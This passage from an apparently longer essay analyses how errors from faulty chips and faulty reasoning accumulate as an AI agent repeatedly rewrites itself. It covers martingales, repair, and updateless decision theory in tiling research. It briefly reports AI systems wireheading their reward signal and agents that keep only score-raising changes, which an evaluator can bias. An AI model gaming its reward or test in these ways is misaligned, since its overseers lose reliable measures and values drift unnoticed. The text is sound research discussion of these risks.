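The table assumes that hardware faults are independent and that logical doubts are shared. Both assumptions can fail.

Suppose, as before, that one chip in a thousand is faulty and errs once in a thousand runs, while the rest never err, for an average of one error per million runs. If the agent uses a new chip for every rewrite, its chance of getting through a billion rewrites without an error is e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. If it uses the same chip throughout, its chance is 99.9%, the chance that the chip isn't faulty. The average error rate is the same in both cases, but staying on one chip concentrates the errors in the few agents whose chip is faulty.

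This is the opposite of the advice for voting within one generation, where using different chips helps because they seldom fail together. An agent could get both benefits by choosing three chips at the start, keeping them, and taking a majority vote. With a perfect vote counter, it could fail only if at least two chips were defective, and the chance of that is about three in a million. But good chips can wear out, and an agent that wants to copy itself widely can't keep to the same three chips.

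A possible flaw in a chip's design can add to the total risk in the same way as a doubt about axioms. If there is a 1% chance that a design has a flaw like the Pentium's, and every generation uses that design, the flaw adds at most one percentage point to the total risk, whether there is one generation or a billion.

Logical errors can be as independent of one another as particle strikes. A composite number passes ten rounds of the Miller–Rabin test with a probability of at most 4⁻¹⁰, or just under one in a million. If an agent on a perfect chip tests a billion composite numbers, choosing new random bases each time, it can expect to wrongly accept up to about 950 of them. Errors would accumulate in the same way if the agent judged each rewrite by a rule of thumb and its misjudgements were unrelated. Even doubts about axioms add up if later generations keep adopting new ones. If they adopt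 a hundred unrelated axioms, each with a 1% chance of being false, the chance that all are true is only about 37%.

We therefore can't determine whether errors come from hardware or from logical ignorance by checking whether they are independent. Risk can accumulate through either an agent's reasoning or its machines, even when the other is sound.

### Risks that shrink

One commenter replied to Yudkowsky that the risk at each step doesn't have to be tiny if it falls quickly enough. Risks of 0.01, 0.001, 0.0001 and so on add up to less than 2%, even if the series never ends. By the same arithmetic, Hume's endless series of doubts would leave some confidence if each doubt were enough smaller than the last.

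Another reader asked how independent risks could fall like that. Independent risks can differ in size, but something would have to make later rewrites safer. The reader thought people or lesser AIs would have to solve many problems for the agent, and found it implausible that they would do enough in time. The first commenter compared the agent to China's economy, which stagnated for a long time and then began to grow more reliably. That comparison shows that a system can become more stable, but not that its risks will fall fast enough.

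An agent can fairly easily make the risk of hardware error shrink with each rewrite. Suppose it allows a 0.6% risk for the first rewrite and divides this by n² for the nth. The total risk stays below 1% however many rewrites it makes, and the allowance for the billionth is 6 × 10⁻²¹. Seven voting copies with independent one-in-a-million error rates already have a lower risk than that.

*Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar budget to the agent's judgement. Its system replaces Schmidhuber's proof that a rewrite is useful with a statistical test. One process proposes rewrites, and another tests whether each improves performance on a chosen measure. Each test gets a share of a fixed error budget. If the tests are valid, this limits the probability that the system will ever accept a rewrite that isn't an improvement.

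The shrinking shares require surprisingly few extra trials. The number of trials in a standard test grows logarithmically as the allowed error probability shrinks, so with the 0.6%/n² budget, the billionth rewrite needs only about nine times as many trials as the first to confirm an improvement of the same size. However, stricter tests reject more real improvements. Wu and colleagues also note that their short demonstration showed that the system can adopt rewrites, but did not show that its error rates hold over a long sequence.

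A more serious limitation is that a rewrite can improve average performance and still cause a rare disaster. The commenter who discussed 10⁻¹⁰⁰ with Yudkowsky pointed out that statistics can establish an average with that much confidence in far fewer than 10¹⁰⁰ trials. About 1.2 million independent trials are enough to estimate an average score between 0 and 1 to within 0.01, with less than a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of being wrong. But Yudkowsky was asking that the rewrite itself have no more than a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of causing a catastrophe. Without further knowledge of how the rewrite works, testing this directly would take around 10¹⁰⁰ trials. A summable budget controls how often the agent gets misleading test results, but a rewrite that passes may still carry a risk that the tests didn't measure.

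### Steinhardt's martingales

Steinhardt thought probability theory offered another way to limit risk over a very long series of rewrites. He suggested using a martingale, a random process whose expected next value always equals its current value. Each rewrite can carry some chance of a step towards failure, as long as the chance of a step away from it balances this.

When Wei Dai asked what the random quantity would be, Fallenstein gave the example of a leader who wants their intergalactic civilisation to survive forever. The random quantity, X, is the fraction of the universe's resources that the civilisation controls.

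1. If X ever reaches 0, the civilisation is finished and X stays at 0.
2. Suppose the leader finds a strategy under which the expected value of X at any later time is at least its present value.
3. X can never be more than 1. Its expected value at a later time therefore can't exceed the probability that X is still above 0 at that time.
4. So the probability of surviving to any later time, however distant, is at least the present value of X.

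For example, suppose the civilisation controls 0.99 of the resources, and at each step it gains or loses 0.01 with equal probability until it has everything or nothing. It has a 99% chance of ending up with everything. (A process whose expected value can rise, as in step 2, is called a submartingale. Fallenstein had used the name for the reverse, which Steinhardt corrected.) For an AI, X would have to measure some quality that reaches 0 only in a catastrophe.

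Fallenstein objected that this mostly restated the goal. Everyone already wanted the agent to have a good chance of never failing, and the condition in step 2 didn't explain how to achieve that.

The condition does rule out a constant independent risk. Suppose the civilisation has a one-in-a-million chance of losing everything at each step. To keep the expected value of X from falling, X has to grow by about a millionth of its value whenever the civilisation survives. Starting from 0.99, X reaches its maximum of 1 after about 10,000 steps. After that, the leader has to eliminate the risk or give up the guarantee. This supports Fallenstein's objection, because eliminating the risk was the original problem.

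Steinhardt replied that rephrasing a problem can matter if it suggests new approaches. For instance, an agent might take a risk only if it expected to learn enough to reduce future risks by a corresponding amount. A designer could combine the danger to humanity and the agent's remaining ignorance in a single score, and require that the agent's actions never increase the expected score. The agent could then accept a somewhat dangerous experiment early on if it made many later rewrites safer, which a fixed limit on the risk of each rewrite would not allow.

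Yudkowsky didn't see where the basic probabilities would come from. Statistical testing can supply them if future cases resemble past ones, but he thought every change of context would break the guarantee. Steinhardt answered that not all statistical tests require independent trials from the same source. Yudkowsky returned to the point in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (October 2014). After 1,000 successful draws from a barrel that never changes, he would trust the next draw. But a real-world attempt after 10,000 successes in simulation is a draw from a different barrel, and becoming superintelligent would change many things that had stayed fixed during testing.

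Both men had a point. Martingale methods don't need the cases to be alike, but they need expected values that are accurate in each new case. If the agent's calculation leaves out a one-in-a-million risk at every rewrite, the calculated score can stay level while the real chance of survival falls towards zero. The missing risk could come from a chip that fails more often than its tests showed, or from a consequence of the new program that the agent hadn't worked out. A martingale can combine both kinds of risk, but the agent has to estimate them by some other method first.

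### Can later generations repair the damage?

So far we have assumed that one catastrophe ends the series of self-modifications. If later generations can find and undo a mistake, errors don't have to be so rare.

Fallenstein described such a case as an outside possibility, in which each rewrite has an independent chance of making an AI "wirehead", or stimulate its own reward signal instead of doing its task. Human operators might repair it every 50,000 rewrites or so. If the risk per rewrite were one in a million, about 5% of these periods would include a failure. Over a billion rewrites, the operators would have to step in about 1,000 times, but the series could continue. This did not reassure Fallenstein, because if the AI eventually found a way to rewrite itself reliably, it would from then on preserve whatever values it had at that moment, including any that had gone wrong unnoticed.

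Repair can provably keep up with a constant rate of hardware faults in a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that reads and writes one symbol at a time on a tape. *A reliable Turing machine* (2021) constructs one that can complete arbitrarily large computations if the probability of a fault at each step is low enough. Repair is difficult because a cluster of faults may leave the machine in the middle of a long stretch of corrupted tape. If every symbol on the tape could also decay at any time, repair would seem to require many parts working in parallel, since one active unit can mend only a fixed number of symbols per step.

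Repair can also handle some faults that occur together. The machine in *A Turing Machine Resisting Isolated Bursts Of Faults* (2012) survives bursts of faults if they are short enough and far enough apart. The gap it needs between bursts grows at most with the square of their length. This result doesn't cover a permanent flaw in a chip's design, which leaves no such gaps.

These constructions assume that the machine's rules are right and that faults are departures from them. If the rules contain a mistake, repair preserves it. Suppose an agent inherits the primality test that reports 25 as prime. Each generation could restore any flipped bits in the test's code and still pass the same bug to the next. A later generation with more time might find the bug, but only if it checks the test by another method, such as dividing 25 by 5. The same problem arises if the inherited mistake is in the checker.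 The University of Cambridge's *who evaluates the evaluator* (2026) argues that the test used to score a self-improving agent limits how far it can improve, because the agent keeps only the changes that raise its score.

Yudkowsky thought it mattered most whether an error affected the agent's beliefs or its goals. In the conversation with Open Philanthropy, he imagined a cosmic ray flipping a bit so that an AI revised its beliefs in the opposite direction from the evidence. Its predictions would then fail, and either its healthy parts could detect the error or the AI would soon stop working. With beliefs, he said, "reality bites back". But if something changed 10% of the utility function that represents the AI's goals, no prediction would fail, and the other 90% would give the AI no obvious way to tell that the change was wrong.

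| Where the error is | Caused by a flipped bit | Caused by faulty reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| In a belief | The agent's memory says that 239,427 is prime, and dividing by 9 exposes the error | A rule of thumb says that 239,427 is prime, and dividing by 9 exposes the error |
| In a goal | The successor pursues the altered goal and sees nothing to correct | The successor pursues the mistranslated goal and sees nothing to correct |

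Some errors in beliefs are just as hard to find. Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's director, gave the example of an AI whose fixed learning method can't represent certain hypotheses. If one of them is true, no amount of evidence will lead the AI to it. Some errors about goals, meanwhile, might be correctable. Steinhardt suggested that an AI could have a general rule for inferring its goals from evidence, in which case a mistaken goal would be much like any other mistaken belief. Yudkowsky accepted that such a rule was possible if someone deliberately built it in, but the rule would still have to survive every rewrite.

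Evolution and culture have changed people an enormous number of times, and another commenter in the 2013 discussion took this as a sign that a long series of modifications can go well. Someone replied that many pre-modern people would consider modern humans monstrous. They would judge the series a failure, though few of their descendants want to reverse it.

Hardware errors in an agent's goals are easier to catch than logical ones if the agent means to pass those goals on unchanged, because a bit-by-bit comparison with the original will reveal a flipped bit without anyone having to understand the goals. But a much smarter successor may need to represent the same goals in a new way, for instance because it has replaced the concepts used to write them. The bits will then differ even if the translation is perfect. To check that the two versions mean the same thing, the agent would have to work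 out what follows from each, and it may not have time.

Repair also requires a later generation to make it. *Programs as Singularities* (2025) notes that an error in a Turing machine's final step can change its output, with no later step to correct it. Any action that a self-modifying agent can't reverse is a final step of this kind, whether a flipped bit or a bad inference led to it.

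## Can one decision rule cover faulty copies and unpredictable ones?

An agent about to build a copy it can't recall has to consider that the copy's chip may fail or that its program may do something the agent didn't foresee. An expected-utility calculation can account for both, because it weights outcomes by their probabilities, whatever the source of those probabilities.

Suppose the agent can build the copy in two ways. Redundant hardware runs every calculation seven times and takes a vote. A copy on it is worth 1, in whatever units the agent uses, and practically never fails. A copy on plain hardware runs seven times faster and is worth 7, unless a fault occurs. The fault has probability f and causes a loss L. The fast copy's expected value is

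7(1 − f) − fL,

which is more than 1 if f is below 6/(7 + L). If L is a million, the threshold is about 6 × 10⁻⁶, so a chip that fails once in a million runs is good enough. Yudkowsky's figure of 2⁻⁶⁴ would be the threshold only if L were about 10²⁰. This is the kind of saving he hoped to get from programs that accept some chance of error.

Suppose the chip is perfect, and the copy is fast because it uses an algorithm that nobody has tested. Let m be the agent's credence that the algorithm will misbehave and cause the same loss. The same inequality applies with m in place of f. If the copy has both a plain chip and an untested algorithm, its total chance of failure is about f + m, which has to stay below the same threshold.

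| Fault rate f | Credence m that the algorithm misbehaves | Expected value of the fast copy | Copy to build |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | 0 | 6 | Fast |
| 0 | 10⁻⁶ | 6 | Fast |
| 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁶ | 5 | Fast |
| 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁵ | −4 | Slow |

The two losses may differ. A flipped bit will often just crash the copy, while a bad algorithm may keep doing damage that nobody notices. The agent can give each risk its own loss and leave the rest of the calculation unchanged.

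The agent still has to estimate f and m from different evidence. About 500,000 runs without a fault would give it 95% confidence that f is below the threshold. The same number of clean trials would give it that confidence about m only if the copy's future tasks resembled the trials.

Further analysis is also worth more when the agent is unsure about the algorithm than when it is unsure about the hardware. Suppose m is one in 100,000 and the chip is perfect. The fast copy has an expected value of about −3, so the agent should build the slow one. But if it could first work out whether the algorithm misbehaves, it would almost always find that it doesn't, and could then build the fast copy. That analysis is worth almost 6. If the one-in-100,000 risk is instead that a particle will strike the chip during a future run, no realistic analysis will tell the agent whether the strike will happen, so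 it can only pay for a better chip.

A defective chip is more like the bad algorithm. Suppose the same average risk arises because one chip in a thousand is defective and errs in 1% of its runs. A thousand test runs would expose such a chip more than 99.99% of the time, and the agent could then choose another. So investigation helps when the fault already exists and the agent can find it, which can be true of hardware as well as software.

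The agent can't yet use the inequality to choose an action, because the figure of 7 is only an assumption. The copy's value depends on how well its decisions turn out, and the agent can't predict the decisions of a copy smarter than itself. Some of those decisions will be to build further copies by the same rule. The agent first needs some reason to think that actions that look good to the copy are good.

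### When the successor knows more

Where a proof exists, it can provide such a reason. If the agent has proved an action safe, the proof still holds for a successor with the same axioms, however many new facts the successor learns. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents*, a short wiki entry, describes trust through proof as belonging to a "deterministic logical system" whose agents share their axioms.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's 2013 draft on tiling also considered replacing proof with probability. They assumed that transistors behave almost deterministically, which sets aside hardware error but leaves the agent uncertain about the rest of the world. Even so, they found that approval based on probability doesn't carry over to a successor with more information, and they illustrated this with an example involving a coin and sums of $50 and $10.

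In a simple version, an agent chooses between a sure $10 and a ticket that pays $50 if a hidden coin has landed heads. The agent hasn't seen the coin, so it values the ticket at $25 and approves of taking it. Its successor will see the coin before choosing. If the coin shows tails, the successor should take the $10, even though the agent currently rates that as the worse choice. If the agent allowed its successor only the actions it approves of now, the successor would take the ticket every time and receive $25 on average. A successor free to use what it sees would take the ticket on heads and the $10 on tails, for an average of $30.

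The agent therefore needs a way to learn from its successor's opinion. Roughly, if the agent knew only that its successor expected $50 from an action, the agent should expect $50 too. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff proposed a formula for trust between such agents, but left the problem open.

Either kind of error can make a rule like this fail, but only if the successor hasn't allowed for it. Suppose the successor's chip misreads the coin once in a thousand times. If the successor knows this, it will value the ticket at $49.95 after reading "heads", and the agent can adopt that figure. The same is true if the successor uses a rule of thumb and knows how often it fails. But if the successor's stored estimates are twice as high as they should be and it doesn't know, the agent should treat an estimate of $50 as $25, whether the cause is a stuck bit or a bad shortcut.

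The successor's estimates also depend on what its own successors will do, so the agent has to reason about reasoners like itself. Abram Demski discussed this in *Seeking Collaborators*, an invitation to join a 2025 project on tiling. MIRI researchers had found a tool, the reflective oracle, that lets an agent reason with probabilities about agents like itself. But it requires computation that can look ahead to the output of any computation, including its own, which no real agent can do.

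Demski told a reader of the invitation that he had lost interest in the older approach, which ran into problems with Löb's theorem. He thought it better to prove that a whole system's safety properties persist than to prove that every action is safe. Researchers could then examine what happens when the proof's assumptions are not exactly true.

### When an agent leaves itself alone

Demski and colleagues started from Stuart Armstrong's observation that Löb's theorem fails for credences, and looked for conditions under which an agent that maximises expected utility does not want to rewrite itself. Their agent follows updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009. It takes the action it would have wanted to commit to before it knew its situation.

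A thought experiment called counterfactual mugging shows why an updateless agent has less reason than most to rewrite itself. Omega, which predicts people perfectly, tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks you for $10. If it lands tails, Omega gives you $100, provided you would have paid the $10 after heads. Someone who sees heads and considers only what they can still gain or lose will refuse. Before the toss, however, a policy of paying was worth $45 on average, so the same person would have wanted to become someone who pays. An updateless agent already follows that policy, so it doesn't need to change itself.

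The theorem concerns the first version of Dai's theory, in which the agent doesn't fix its whole plan at the start. When it observes something, it considers each available action, supposes that it takes that action whenever it makes that observation, and picks the one with the highest expected utility under its initial probabilities. The agent knows its decision procedure in advance but doesn't know which actions it will choose.

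This version can fail to coordinate with itself. In an example from Demski and colleagues, an agent must press a red or a green button on two occasions, and forgets the first press before the second. It gets $10 if it presses green both times, $5 if it presses red both times, and otherwise nothing. Suppose it is 80% sure that it presses red on the other occasion. Red then has an expected value of $4 and green only $2, so it presses red. If it could rewire itself to press green the second time, it could press green now and collect $10, so it has an excellent reason to modify itself.

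The theorem states that the agent never strictly prefers a self-modifying action to the best ordinary one, given five assumptions:

1. Each self-modification fixes the agent's response in exactly one other situation, and can't force a further self-modification.
2. Rewiring itself is worth exactly as much to the agent as pretending to do so and giving that response anyway.
3. The agent expects at least as much from "my best present action, plus whatever my calculation picks as the other half of the best pair" as from the best pair of specific actions.
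4. The agent is certain that the later action that looks best on its own also belongs to the best pair.
5. The agent is certain that it will choose by this rule.

In the two-button proof, the second assumption makes rewiring worth the same as pressing green now, while pretending to rewire, and pressing green later anyway. That can't be worth more than the best pair of presses. By the third assumption, the agent's best present press, together with whatever its calculation picks later, has an expected value at least as high as that pair's. By the fourth, that later press is the one it would choose by considering the later occasion alone, and by the fifth, it is the press the agent already expects. So its best present press, without rewiring, is worth at least as much as rewiring. The agent that was 80% sure of red wanted to be rewired because it violates the fourth assumption.

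Demski and colleagues describe their results as mathematical sketches and criticise the third assumption themselves. Under this assumption, the agent doesn't have to know which action it will choose, but it must either know or overestimate how good that action will be. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is. Since an overestimate is enough, the theorem doesn't prove that the agent's trust in itself is deserved. An agent that wrongly believed its later choices were infallible could satisfy the assumption more easily than one with a realistic view.

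The theorem also excludes hardware error. It assumes that every self-modification is certain to work, and its fifth assumption is that the agent is certain it will take the action its rule picks. Demski and colleagues think that any tiling theorem needs the world to be "fair", which means, among other things, that agents aren't penalized for running on one type of processor rather than another. The choice between redundant and plain hardware is unfair in this sense, because the same program has different prospects on each.

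In this formalism, an agent's behaviour is a fixed list with one action for each possible observation. The list can't represent an action that comes out differently once in a million runs, so it doesn't support the argument that a fair world may punish behaviour and a faulty chip changes what the copy does.

Even a small fault rate can reverse the conclusion. Suppose the agent is sure that its later calculation will pick green, but its chip presses the wrong button once in a thousand times. Pressing green now is worth $9.99. If rewiring is certain to work and makes the later press reliable, it is worth $10, so the agent should rewire. This is sensible, like writing down a checked answer instead of redoing the sum on a calculator that sometimes makes mistakes. The same one-cent difference would arise if the chip were perfect but the later calculation, short of time, picked the wrong button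 once in a thousand times.

### Test results and thoughts

Demski and colleagues hoped to use logical inductors to avoid requiring logical omniscience. Their attempt showed that learning about a chip differs from learning by thinking.

An updateless agent judges every choice by the probabilities it started with, but starting with a poor estimate of its chip's fault rate is usually not dangerous. Suppose tests show that the chip fails once in a thousand runs, when the agent had expected something closer to one in a million. The agent chooses the response to that test result that looks best by its original probabilities. If the response has negligible effects on the cases in which the tests come out differently, the agent makes the same choice as if it had updated on the tests.

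A variant of counterfactual mugging shows when the two answers differ. Omega uses a biased coin and shows you some tosses before the one that counts. If Omega bases its payment on what you would do after seeing those same tosses, you should use them to estimate the bias, and pay if the chance of heads seems to be below 10/11. If Omega instead considers what you would do after every series of tosses you might have seen, you should ignore the tosses you saw and pay.

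Demski and colleagues want an agent to treat the results of thinking in the same way, using them unless it has a good reason not to. They see two obstacles. A logical inductor's first prices can be almost anything, so an updateless agent would be holding itself to basically arbitrary judgements. It is also unclear what should count as an observation when an agent learns by thinking. They propose counting the agent's entire state of belief, but an inductor prices only finitely many sentences at any moment, and a sentence listing all those prices would be far longer than any sentence it has priced. Sam Eisenstat devised a modified inductor that deals with the length problem, but Demski and colleagues say several other problems remain.

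So updateless decision theory already has a clear way to handle the report of a chip test, but not a theorem the agent has just worked out. An agent could put f and m into the same inequality and still have no principled way to revise m.

### Leaving room for error

*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, a set of notes from September 2025 or later, tries to remove the theorem's assumption of omniscience. Eduard Kapelko probably wrote the notes. They appear on the website of Ed, a mathematics PhD student whose listed projects include a "cyclic ablation paper", which is probably Kapelko's *Cyclic Ablation* (2025).

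The notes first weaken the theorem's third assumption by letting the value the agent expects from its later choice fall short of the best pair's value by up to some amount ε. The conclusion weakens by the same amount, so the agent never prefers a self-modification to the best ordinary action by more than ε. The error doesn't grow because the proof uses the third assumption only once and every later step is an exact equality. In the example with two buttons, a later choice worth one cent less than the best one can justify rewiring only if the rewiring costs less than a cent.

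The fourth and fifth assumptions require certainty. An agent that is short of time may misjudge what its options are worth, and it may also misidentify the best one. The notes measure the second kind of mistake by the agent's own credences that the relevant choices will be wrong. With utility on a scale from 0 to 1, each of these assumptions adds an error of at most the sum of two such credences, so two credences of one in a million add at most two in a million. The total error is the sum of the errors from the three assumptions.

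*Tiling Without Omniscience* shows that, under suitable conditions, the agent's average error tends to zero over an endless series of rounds. Hypotheses recommend pairs of actions and predict their rewards, and the agent keeps testing them and follows those whose predictions prove accurate. If the best pair is better than every other by a definite margin, the proportion of rounds in which the agent chooses it tends to 1.

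An average can tend to zero while the mistakes continue forever. Suppose the agent goes wrong in rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on. It makes a thousand mistakes in the first million rounds and a million in the first trillion, so the proportion falls from one in a thousand to one in a million. That would be acceptable for small bets, but not if each mistake carries the same independent chance of catastrophe. The notes also don't establish how fast the average falls. Demski had raised a similar doubt about a different proposal in his exchange with the reader of *Seeking Collaborators*, saying that interesting learning systems take too long to converge for us to rely on what they converge to.

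Knowing the value of every pair of actions isn't enough either. In an example from the notes, an agent chooses between two actions now, and the outcome also depends on what it does later.

| Present action | Value if the agent later does X | Value if the agent later does Y |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.1 |

Action A is better whatever happens later. But suppose the agent believes it will do Y later if it does A now, and X later if it does B now. It then compares 0.2 with 0.8 and chooses B. To exclude such cases, the notes first assume that what the agent does on one occasion is no evidence about what it does on the other. This is a strong assumption, because the same program makes both choices.

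A weaker condition requires only that no other present action would have done better than the one the agent actually takes, whatever it does later. The agent can check this itself, but it may then settle for behavior that isn't the best available.

The remaining option is exploration. The agent commits to trying every pair of ordinary actions repeatedly, but ever more rarely, and so learns from experience which is best. *Probabilistic Tiling (Preliminary Attempt)*, a post on an earlier tiling argument, notes that the argument fails if the agent explores, because one step requires the agent to take the action with the highest expected utility. In *Tiling Without Omniscience*, exploration becomes so rare that its effect on the average disappears.

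The agent can explore without making an irreversible self-modification. Under the theorem's second assumption, a rewrite that makes the agent press green later is worth the same as pressing green later without the rewrite, so the agent can try the new behaviour first. This works for program changes as long as each rewrite determines a single response. It doesn't help the agent assess a copy on a plain chip, because the agent would be imitating the copy on its own hardware.

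### A chip that goes on failing

The notes are about limits on reasoning, so treating a hardware fault as another of these errors is an inference from their definitions, but the definitions fit well. The error from the fifth assumption depends on how likely it is that the agent's choice isn't the best one. A choice that went wrong because of a flipped bit counts the same as one that went wrong because the agent ran out of time.

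For actions that the agent might well take anyway, a fault rate of one in a million would add about two in a million to the limit on how much the agent can prefer a self-modification. Outcomes in the choice between the two copies range from a loss of a million to a gain of 7, so the addition comes to about 2 units, which is no longer negligible when the fast copy's whole advantage is 6.

Actions that the agent hardly ever takes are a more serious problem. The agent evaluates pressing red by supposing that it does so and working out what would follow. If its rule almost always picks green, and a one-in-a-million fault makes it press the other button, then learning that it has pressed red would be evidence of a fault.

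| Credence that the rule will pick red | Probability of a fault, if the agent presses red |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | One in a million |
| 0.01 | One in 10,000 |
| One in a million | 0.5 |
| One in a billion | 0.999 |

Suppose red is worth 10 and green 5, but a fault costs 1,000 in repairs. An agent in the last row expects to lose about 989 by pressing red, so it presses green. Because it never presses red, it can't discover its mistake, and its confidence that it will pick green turns out to be justified. An agent in the second row expects to gain about 9.9 from red, so it presses red. Logical uncertainty helps here because an agent that hasn't worked out its own choice doesn't treat one option as a sign of broken hardware.

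Exploration would also help. If the agent pressed a random button 1% of the time, most presses of red would come from exploration, and the agent would learn from them what red is really worth. But the notes require exploration to become ever rarer, and faults may not become rarer too. Once exploration is rarer than faults, most presses of red will again be accidents, and the agent will need a reliable record of which presses it intended.

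Faults that occur at a constant rate also prevent the average error from vanishing. The notes prove that the agent's doubts about its later choices fade only if those choices are right with probability 1. If a fault spoils one choice in a million, an agent with accurate beliefs will keep assigning faults about that probability. If its credence fell to zero, a trader could make unlimited profits by betting on faults. If mistakes in reasoning occurred only in the square-numbered rounds, they would become as rare as the faults after about a trillion rounds. From then on, more learning would hardly reduce the total error rate.

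How much error remains permanently depends partly on what the agent counts as an action. Suppose faults occur only between the agent's decision and the button press. The agent can evaluate "try to press green" instead of "press green" and learn from experience what trying is worth, faults included. Its judgement will then contain no error, although it will still sometimes lose money. But a fault inside the calculation can make the agent try to press the wrong button. If such faults continue at a constant rate, the agent will keep getting less than it could have with a correct calculation on the same chip.

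Demski has since moved some way towards including faults in the description of actions. *Understanding Trust Project Update*, from January 2026, explains that his first paper treated self-modifying actions as a separate class that was certain to work. In his next, *Communication & Trust*, the agent believes that every action has some chance of disrupting its computation. A robot climbing a ladder, for example, might fall and damage its processor without intending to modify itself. The paper grew out of a suggestion by Scott Garrabrant, one of the inventors of logical induction. According to Demski's writing notes of October 2025, Garrabrant thought that letting different instances of the agent communicate could improve the theorems.

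If all of an agent's actions carry the same risk of disruption, with the same consequences, the risk lowers the expected value of every action but doesn't change how they rank. A particle strike that is equally likely whatever the agent does therefore makes no difference to most of its choices. The risk matters when it depends on the action, as when the agent chooses whether to build a copy on plain or redundant hardware.

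A copy also raises a problem that doesn't arise when an agent rewires one of its own responses. In *Tiling Without Omniscience*, the agents before and after the change share a single set of prices, so the earlier agent needs no separate reason to trust the later one. A successor that runs its own inductor has its own prices, and the notes leave this case open. Demski has offered to supervise a project on a similar question. According to MATS, a programme that pairs new researchers with mentors, the project is about when one inductor should trust another, where one represents the progress of human science and philosophy and the other the progress of AI.
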